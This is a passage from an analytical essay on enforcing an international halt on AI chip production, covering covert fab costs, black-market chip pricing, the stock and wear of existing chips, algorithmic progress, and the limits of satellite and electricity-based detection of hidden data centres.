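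A covert chip with a capital cost of $18,500 could therefore, in theory, undercut Nvidia's price. But that figure covers only the processor fab. The covert manufacturer would also need memory, which is harder to get. Memory's share of component spending on AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Making memory in a hidden plant would add further equipment and scrap costs.

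Design adds less to the cost per chip, but it is also expensive at low volume. Branwen quotes a 2012 estimate that a complex 14 nm chip would cost $200 million to $500 million to design. Spread over 21.6 million chips, $500 million is about $23 per chip, but over 216,000 chips it is about $2,300. A government could steal an existing design, but its engineers would still have to adapt it to their own manufacturing process.

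### What the open market pays for

The companies that buy AI chips, and the many more people who buy phones, laptops and cars, keep the equipment makers in business, fund research and give engineers enough practice to become good at their work.

The experience curve, described earlier, gives a rough measure of what this practice is worth. If costs fall by a fraction *r* each time cumulative output doubles, then after *k* doublings they are

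(1 − *r*)^*k*

of what they were. Suppose *r* is 20%. The large lawful fab makes 100 times as many chips as the covert one, which is about 6.6 doublings, so its experience would bring its unit cost down to 23% of the covert fab's. With an *r* of 10%, its cost would be about half. Part of this gap is already in the table, because higher yields are one of the things that manufacturers learn to achieve.

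Practice improves quality as well. Branwen cites the computer that engineers built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the 1940s. They found that expensive vacuum tubes sold for their long life were often less reliable than ordinary ones made in large batches. They used the 6J6, a common tube that the military had needed in quantity during the war, for 1,979 of the machine's 3,474 tubes. A covert fab would lack this advantage, since it would make few chips and its customers couldn't easily return the bad ones.

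A small market makes research even harder to fund. In 2009 the chip industry spent about $30 billion, or 17% of its revenue, on research and development, according to figures quoted by Branwen. If the covert fab sold all 216,000 chips for $30,000 each and spent the same share, it would have about $1.1 billion a year for research, less than 4% of the industry's 2009 spending. That might be enough to keep an old process working, but not to develop one that took an industry decades.

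Even governments rely on the commercial market. As noted earlier, Lieberman objected to a government-owned fab partly because the military would lose the savings and advances it gets from companies that serve ordinary customers. According to BCG and SIA, dividing the world into self-sufficient regions would raise chip prices by 35% to 65%, even though those regions would still have large, lawful markets. The extra running costs could reach $125 billion a year, almost equal to the industry's 2019 profit of $126 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. BCG has also warned that excessive trade restrictions could undermine the scale on which further investment depends.

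A broader halt would destroy more of the industry that a secret manufacturer would rely on. If governments banned only AI chips, sales of phone and computer processors would continue to support ASML, the material suppliers and thousands of trained engineers. A secret manufacturer could try to buy from the same companies and hire the same people. If governments banned all advanced chips, the suppliers would lose most of the business that justifies their newest machines, and engineers would retire or move to other work. After ten years, a secret fab would have to find people who hadn't made an advanced chip since the ban. A ban on all advanced chips would therefore make secret manufacture much harder, but only by doing far more damage to the lawful economy.

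### What enforcement does to spending

Economists have mostly studied illegal markets through drugs. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, start with a market in which many sellers compete and can always get another unit at the same cost. Arrests and confiscations raise that cost, and the sellers pass the increase on to their customers. The effect then depends on the elasticity of demand, *ε*, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. For small changes, total spending changes by

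Δ*R* = (1 + *ε*)Δ*c*,

where Δ*c* is the percentage increase in the cost of supply.

Studies of illegal drugs tend to put the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, at about −0.5, although the estimates vary a lot. If enforcement raised the cost of drugs by 10%, consumption would then fall by 5% but spending would rise by about 5%. Since competition leaves sellers with no profit on average, all the extra spending would go into producing, hiding and moving the drugs.

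The formula works only for small changes. If the elasticity stays the same as the price increases tenfold, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity of demand | Quantity still bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 56% | 5.6 times as much |
| −0.5 | 32% | 3.2 times as much |
| −1 | 10% | unchanged |
| −2 | 1% | one-tenth as much |

Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity for AI chips, but memory gives a hint. In late 2025 demand for DRAM exceeded supply by about 10%, and manufacturers paid 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to Michigan Public's *Memory loss* (2025). If the 50% increase was just enough to bring demand back into line with supply, the elasticity would be

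ln(1 / 1.1) / ln(1.5) ≈ −0.24.

This is very rough, because demand was still growing and analysts expected another 40% increase the following quarter. It also covers only a few months. Over several years, companies could use less memory or write more efficient software.

Some buyers of illegal AI chips would probably tolerate higher prices than others. A company has to earn back what it pays, so a large enough price increase would deter it. A government that thinks AI could decide a war might pay almost anything. As the price rose, companies would drop out first, leaving a smaller market made up mostly of the buyers that most worry other governments.

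Becker and colleagues also work out what a smuggler has to charge. Let *c* be the ordinary cost of a unit, *A* the cost of avoiding the police, *p* the chance of losing the unit to them, and *F* the penalty. The competitive price is

(*c* + *A* + *pF*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose that, per chip, *c* is $40,000, *A* is $5,000 and *F* is $20,000. If the police seize 20% of the chips, the price is $61,250. If they seize half, it is $110,000, and at 80% it is $305,000. The price climbs steeply because revenue from the chips that get through must cover the losses on those seized. Harsher penalties also increase the profits of smugglers who escape, though the average smuggler is no better off.

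The model fits today's smuggling better than a halt, because it assumes that sellers can always get more goods at the same cost. After a halt, they could sell only chips that had already been made. Becker and colleagues show that when supply responds little to price, a given increase in enforcement has less effect on both price and quantity. A thief who could get $200,000 for a stolen chip would still sell it if the sale required $50,000 in bribes, so enforcement would mostly reduce the thief's profit.

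Whether enforcement is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. Becker and colleagues calculate that, with a demand elasticity of −0.5, a war on drugs makes sense only if the harm drugs do to society is more than twice their value to users. For a $30,000 chip, the harm would have to exceed $60,000, or $1.2 trillion across roughly 20 million chips. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of the world's output, a 1.2% chance of the chips causing it would be enough to reach that threshold. This assumes that every chip adds the same risk. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would consider the threshold easily met, but those who think the risk is negligible would see no benefit from enforcement.

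A 68% cut in drug consumption would be a historic success, but an AI agreement that cut the total number of chips by as much could still fail if one buyer collected enough of them to break it. About 32 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in a year. If the price rose tenfold to $300,000 each, they would cost $9.6 million, which many criminals and any government could afford. Ten thousand would cost $3 billion. High prices would therefore deter large projects more than ones just above the limit.

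### A tax instead of a ban

Becker and colleagues conclude that a tax on lawful production can reduce consumption more than a ban. If the authorities can make secret production more expensive than the taxed lawful product, buyers have no reason to choose the illegal product. Illegal producers then leave the market largely because lawful ones undercut them, and the government collects tax revenue instead of spending money on prisons.

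Competition from legal producers is one reason to prefer a cap or monitored production to a halt. Nvidia can make a B200 for $6,400, so it could easily undercut a covert manufacturer even if it paid a tax of several thousand dollars per chip. A halt would remove this competition and leave every customer to the covert manufacturer.

The argument is weaker for chips than for drugs, though. People could divert new lawful chips, and a government planning to break the agreement might not be allowed to buy them at any price, so it would still want a secret fab. A tax would work best against secret manufacturers seeking a profit.

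### Why drugs are a poor guide

It takes very little capital to enter the drug trade. Branwen points out that people can grow cannabis easily and make methamphetamine in a bathroom. When the police close one laboratory, somebody can open another within weeks. People often cite the failure of drug prohibition as evidence that no ban can stop a profitable trade, but it is weaker evidence about trades that take more capital to enter.

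According to Becker and colleagues, most lawful alcohol producers left the business during American Prohibition, and people who were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. These newcomers probably had higher production costs than the old breweries, because otherwise they would have dominated the lawful trade before Prohibition. They were still able to brew beer, but if TSMC stopped making AI chips, no illegal producer could replace it with only bribes and a warehouse.

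The trade in existing chips is much more like the drug trade than secret chip production is. It takes little capital, many people can do it, and a new seller can replace one who goes to prison. So the history of drugs is a reason to expect an active black market in existing chips, but not secret fabs.

### Would rich buyers keep the industry alive?

In 2012, readers of Branwen's essay debated what would happen if somebody destroyed several fabs. One thought the damage would hardly matter, because fabs cost only a few billion dollars each and many people in rich countries would pay ten times as much for their electronics if they had no cheaper choice. This reader also thought that wealth is so unequal that the luxury market alone could support the industry and its research, and that a tenfold price increase would undo only about five years of Moore's law.

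Branwen replied that he couldn't pay ten times as much, and that the increase would be catastrophic for large technology companies, whose budgets were already sensitive to costs such as electricity. He added that Intel's most expensive processor on one large retail site cost about $1,050, which suggested that few people would pay more. The reader answered that cheaper processors were holding the price down.

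In the table's terms, they disagreed about the elasticity of demand. A tenfold price increase more than triples the industry's revenue if the elasticity is −0.5, but cuts it by 90% if the elasticity is −2.

Today's prices suggest that the reader was closer to the truth, since Nvidia sells chips for about thirty times as much as that Intel processor. In September 2026 the cloud company Nebius raised its rents for some Nvidia chips by 17% to 21%, its second increase in three months, after signing four contracts worth an average of more than $1 billion each (Gopal and Jayaprakash, *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*). But the main buyers are companies that expect to make money from the chips, not rich people buying luxuries, so their willingness to pay could fall quickly if AI became less profitable. Shares in AI companies dropped sharply in October 2026,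 partly because investors doubted that heavily indebted data-centre operators would earn enough.

The critic who thought chips would be politically harder to control than bombs also objected that we can learn little about the long run from a shortage, because investors care about future returns. If a fab burns down and prices rise, building another becomes more attractive. Sabotage would have a lasting effect only if it happened often enough to lower the returns investors expect.

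The October 2011 floods in Thailand tested this argument. They hit an area with a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing capacity. Branwen had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51 that March. Prices had been halving about every year, so he expected the same capacity to cost about $25 a year later. It cost $100, four times what he expected, which put prices about two years behind the trend.

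Manufacturers restored their output by September 2012, but prices took longer to recover. The backup company Backblaze paid $0.04 per gigabyte just before the floods and as much as $0.06 afterwards, and didn't pay $0.04 again until September 2013. The critic had seen no reason for prices in 2013 to be above their long-term trend, but they were. Even Branwen underestimated prices in all four of his predictions about the recovery. By August 2014 a dollar bought 33 gigabytes instead of the 79 he had predicted.

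It isn't clear how much of this the floods caused. The industry had been merging into three manufacturers, which reduced competition, and consumers were moving from desktop computers to tablets. The slower decline in prices also lasted long after the factories had recovered. The critic correctly predicted that the manufacturers would rebuild, but was wrong about prices.

Toshiba's power failures support the critic more clearly. The 2010 failure cut the company's flash memory production for the quarter by about 20%, but the plant soon recovered and Toshiba stayed in the business. A covert fab might not recover so easily, because its managers couldn't call in the machine makers or claim on insurance, and there would probably be no second fab to fill the gap.

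The present memory shortage shows that high prices attract investment, but that the investment takes years to yield more chips. In late 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that memory makers were expanding, but that their new factories for ordinary chips wouldn't open until 2027 or 2028. In 2026, when the price of memory for AI servers was expected to increase fourfold over the year, Deloitte didn't expect the added supply until 2029 or 2030.

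Accidents leave investors hoping for high returns, but a lasting halt would not, because no bank could lawfully lend money for a new AI chip fab, however much buyers offered for its chips. A law could therefore lower expected returns, as the critic thought necessary, more reliably than sabotage could. Only people willing to build in secret would then profit from the high prices.

### Why criminals and states face different limits

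The best chip a criminal could make in a covert fab would probably be similar to an A100, and it would be worth about $50,000 at the prices Chinese buyers pay. They pay $3 million for a server with eight B300s, or about $375,000 per chip, and a B300 does roughly the work of seven A100s.

That is well above the capital cost of $18,500 per chip. But if the nuclear record is a guide, a covert fab would have about a 50% chance of being discovered before it started production. To make up for this risk, an investor would want at least twice as much from a successful fab, or $37,000 per chip, before paying for memory, packaging, materials and staff. That would leave little profit. If the supply chain also had to be rebuilt, the price would have to rise almost fourfold to cover the capital cost of $185,000 per chip, even with nothing added for the risk.

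Prices could rise that much after a halt, so the cost per chip doesn't rule out criminal manufacture. The bigger obstacle is that criminals would have to spend $20 billion or more before selling anything. Building a fab would also take years and thousands of transactions with suppliers, with no courts to enforce the contracts. A smuggler can start with one server and get the money back within weeks, so criminals would probably have little reason to build a fab instead.

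A government doesn't need to make a profit, and it can use its own police to protect the project instead of hiding from them. Spread over five years, $200 billion is $40 billion a year, about as much as TSMC spent on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly 0.2% of China's national income. Governments have paid for comparable projects before. According to Branwen, the Manhattan Project cost $25 billion to $30 billion in 2012 dollars and employed 130,000 people.

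A shortage of machines and skill holds back a large state much more than a shortage of money. China has already spent heavily on its chip industry, but the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says the country still can't make leading AI chips at the scale, yield or quality it needs, despite having some of the world's best AI engineers. The committee blames weak manufacturing equipment. It has a reason to stress the importance of this equipment, because it wants tighter controls on it, but SMIC's dependence on imported machines supports its view.

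Controls on machines, parts and servicing would therefore do more to stop a state than measures that raised the price of its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also recommend tracking chipmaking equipment, particularly as better software reduces the hardware needed to break an agreement. The protection could disappear if someone invented a way to make AI chips without a huge fab, which *The Closing Window* raises as a speculative possibility. With small, cheap factories, criminals could make chips too, much as they make drugs.

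## How long a halt would matter: existing chips, older factories and better software

A halt would stop the supply of new advanced chips, but the chips already in data centres would keep running. Older factories could go on making less advanced chips, and researchers could develop software that gets more out of each chip. A halt would therefore delay dangerous AI only for as long as these alternatives couldn't make up for the missing chips.

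### How many chips exist, and who has them

The usual figure for the world's stock of AI chips, 20.2 million, is Epoch AI's estimate of sales through 2025. It is measured in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each model's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so one of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as about 2.3. Most of the estimates behind the total could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they don't subtract retired chips.

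The stock has grown a lot since then. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, which a Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), dates from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. If the stock grew at that rate from the end of 2025, it reached about 33 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. That is roughly consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate of more than 30 million for the United States alone in October.

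The date of a halt therefore matters a great deal. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the stock is on course to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028.

Most of the stock has a known owner. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to particular companies, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100-equivalents would still be enough for a company to do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

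Data on who owns chips doesn't show where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes smuggled chips from its total for China, so it may still list some of them under the company that first bought them.

Researchers have located a smaller share. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI had identified data centres holding 15% of the 20.2 million, but that percentage dates from November 2025, when the total was lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that 13 American sites then held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center* put the located share at 26% by March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated it at 44%, across 86 sites, by September.

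The other 56% isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI works from public sources and looks for the largest sites first. A government could order its companies to report their chips.

### How quickly chips wear out

MIRI argues that countries outside its agreement would gradually lose their useful AI hardware, because "chips break down with use and become obsolete with age". Obsolescence would matter much less under a complete halt, because no newer chips would appear. Under monitored production, which MIRI prefers, members would keep getting better chips and outsiders would fall behind.

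Public measurements of breakdowns are rare. Meta published one in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors interrupted the work 148 times and faulty high-bandwidth memory 72 times. If each interruption meant one dead chip, the yearly failure rate would be

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%.

Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, so the permanent losses would be lower. But the chips were fairly new, and older equipment tends to fail more often.

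How long chips stay useful is also uncertain. Alphabet writes off its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025. These accounting periods reflect competition from newer chips as well as wear. A Google executive said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use, and customers still rent the A100, which came out in 2020. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years but that the exact lifespan is controversial.

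If a share *f* of the working chips fails each year, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*. With *f* at 10%, half the chips would still work after about six and a half years, and about a third after ten. The stocks would therefore shrink, as MIRI says, but slowly.

Wear would matter even less to a small project. If an owner hid 10,000 H100s and 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, more than 32 would still work after 50 years, and 32 are enough to reach the MIRI draft's training limit in a year. No real cluster would last that long, since its fans, power supplies and network switches would also fail, but the owner could keep spare chips in storage and take parts from dead servers.

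### What older factories could supply

A halt might cover only the newest process nodes and leave production at older fabs unrestricted. The table uses manufacturers' published specifications to show how many older chips would match one H100 and how much more electricity they would use. It excludes losses from connecting the chips.

| Chip | Year | Process | Chips to match one H100 | Power compared with one H100 |
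|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 5 nm class | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 3.2 | 1.8 times |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 7.9 | 3.4 times |
| Google TPU v1 | 2015 | 28 nm | 22 | 2.3 times |

The V100's 12 nm process is a refinement of TSMC's 16 nm node, which belongs to the same generation as other companies' 14 nm. Some of the V100's disadvantage comes from its older design, so a modern chip made on the same process would probably perform better.

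The 28 nm figures look surprisingly good because Google's chip did only 8-bit arithmetic. It could run finished models but not train them, and its memory was about a hundred times slower than the H100's. A 28 nm chip suitable for training would do worse. If the 28 nm process needed twice as much silicon and power as the V100's process for the same work, matching an H100 would take about 16 chips and seven times the electricity.

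These penalties matter a lot for a very large project. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the most powerful AI data centre, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Matching it would take almost nine million V100s, and the chips alone would draw about 2.6 gigawatts. At 30 working chips per wafer, a large fab that processes 600,000 wafers a year would need nearly six months to make them.

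A small project could easily tolerate the penalties of using older chips. About 250 V100s could do the work of 32 H100s. They would draw 76 kilowatts, and their dies would fit on nine wafers.

Inspectors would struggle to find so few wafers. If a fab processed 20,000 wafers a month and nine carried AI chips, inspectors would need to check about 5,000 to have a 90% chance of finding one, based on the sampling formula given earlier. High-bandwidth memory, which the V100 also needs, might again be the best obstacle.

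Older fabs are also much more widespread. TSMC, Samsung, UMC, GlobalFoundries and SMIC all make 28 nm chips, and the countries with such fabs include Taiwan, South Korea, China, Japan, Singapore, the United States and Germany. Fewer countries can make 14 or 16 nm chips. All these fabs supply carmakers and industrial equipment makers, so closing them would do enormous damage to the ordinary economy. China can also make 7 nm chips on its DUV lines.

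A ban based on a chip's performance could leave older factories open, but inspectors would then have to supervise many more than the two or three factories that make most AI chips today.

### What better software does to the stock

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computing needed for a given result. It comes from better model designs, training methods and data. If training a model takes 3 × 10^24 operations one year and 10^24 the next, the same chips can train three such models in the time they once needed for one.

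The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. That is a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

Later estimates vary even more. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that the improvement was about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the efficiency of running finished models improved about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. In December 2025, Aaron Scher, one of the researchers behind the MIRI draft, suggested in a quick analysis that the computing needed to match existing models might be falling 60-fold a year. His figure would be alarming if it were right, because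 an outsider would be trying to match existing models.

Suppose that a tenth of the world's chips fail each year and that the computing needed falls threefold. The stock's effective power is then multiplied each year by

0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

The table keeps the 10% failure rate and varies the pace of software.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Effective power after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
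| None | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1.1-fold | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 1.8-fold | 1.6 | 11 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 143 |
| 5.3-fold | 4.8 | about 2,500 |

Chip wear would cancel out better software only if the computing needed for a given task fell by less than about 10% a year. If it fell threefold a year, two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel the gain. MIRI acknowledges that better algorithms could eventually erase the advantage held by members of its proposed agreement, but expects that a state with little computing power would need many years to achieve this.

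A halt would still delay the growth of effective computing power. Without one, if the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year and software improved threefold, effective power would grow 7.8-fold a year and increase a thousandfold in about 3.4 years. With a halt, the same increase would take about seven years, or about 14 if software improved only 1.8-fold a year. The calculation assumes that production could otherwise keep up its present pace, so it may overstate the delay.

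### Would research slow down too?

A halt might slow the improvements in algorithms that could undermine it, because researchers need computers to discover them. Researchers try many ideas on small models, then have to test the promising ones on larger models, because some ideas stop helping as models grow. If the supply of computing stopped growing, they would have to share the same chips among all these tests.

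Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested on small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing used.

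This is reassuring because small projects may benefit much less from better algorithms than the usual threefold figure suggests, and progress may slow if nobody can train larger models. But the study covers a period when computing was growing quickly, so it can't show how researchers would adapt if that growth stopped.

Economic evidence is mixed on whether researchers' work can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this using data from four AI companies. It can in their first model, but in their second, which accounts for how expensive frontier experiments have become, research needs both, so a shortage of computing power would hold it back. Data from four companies gives little basis for choosing between the models.

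A halt also wouldn't immediately limit the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, they use only part of the world's AI computing power and may take a much larger share within a few years. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 8% of the world's stock, and its computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. If it could outbid everyone else for existing chips, it could keep growing at that rate for nearly two years after production stopped.

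A production halt alone would let companies move chips from other uses into research. The MIRI draft would prevent this by limiting training as well as production.

### Which controls fail first

As software improves, governments would have to lower the compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which they treat a project as able to break the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a control no longer works its "enforcement breaking point", and conclude that the search for hidden data centres would reach it before control of fabs did.

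Watching chips in declared data centres should keep working for longer. Inspectors can monitor every chip, however low the threshold is, and cut the power if they are in doubt. The cost would rise because more people could break the agreement. Tracking new chips from the fab has the same advantage, although smaller thefts would become more useful to thieves.

Finding a hidden data centre is different, because inspectors don't know which building to look at, and small data centres resemble ordinary buildings.

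| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What it looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A fairly small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | A building with chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

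Other researchers are more cautious about satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no clear signs outside. Epoch AI estimates a site's power partly by counting the fans on its cooling equipment, a method that can be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch also warns that it may miss obscure sites and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

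Electricity records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses also use about 100 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors can completely rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Whether this matters depends on the training limit. The MIRI draft sets it at 10^24 operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) at 10^25, and both Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Aguirre (2025) at 10^27. The table assumes each H100 runs at half speed for a year and uses about a kilowatt, including its share of the server's power.

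| Training limit | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power | Above the 10-megawatt satellite limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 32 | 32 kilowatts | No |
| 10^25 | 320 | 320 kilowatts | No |
| 10^27 | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | Yes |

Satellites already can't reliably enforce the MIRI draft's limit, because a 10-megawatt site, the smallest that Clymer's classifier reliably finds, could reach it in a little over a day. Satellites could help to enforce a limit of 10^27 operations, but perhaps not for long. If the computing needed for the same result fell threefold a year, then after about a year of progress a 10-megawatt site could achieve in a year of running what now takes 10^27 operations.

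Inspectors would have to rely more on information from people. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. But they share Harack and colleagues' doubts about whistleblower programmes. A container of 100 chips might need only a few trusted technicians, leaving few potential whistleblowers.

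A halt would make the search for hidden chips easier, since smugglers would have no newly made legal chips to add to the stock. But any chips that inspectors missed would become more dangerous as software improved, even as some of them broke down.

Control of fabs might fail sooner than Koopmanschap and Barten expect, because their analysis excludes consumer graphics cards. According to Nvidia's specifications, about 190 RTX 4090 gaming cards could perform as many operations per second as 32 H100s. The slow connections between the cards would waste much of this computing power today, but researchers are developing training methods that need less communication.

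The MIRI draft lets its technical body tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, unless the council objects. A lower limit would in theory keep up with better software, but it would add thousands of buildings to the search. The draft also bans some AI research to slow progress in software. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest estimating how much such a ban would help. A research ban would be much harder to enforce than a ban on chips, which is why Berglas chose to target hardware.
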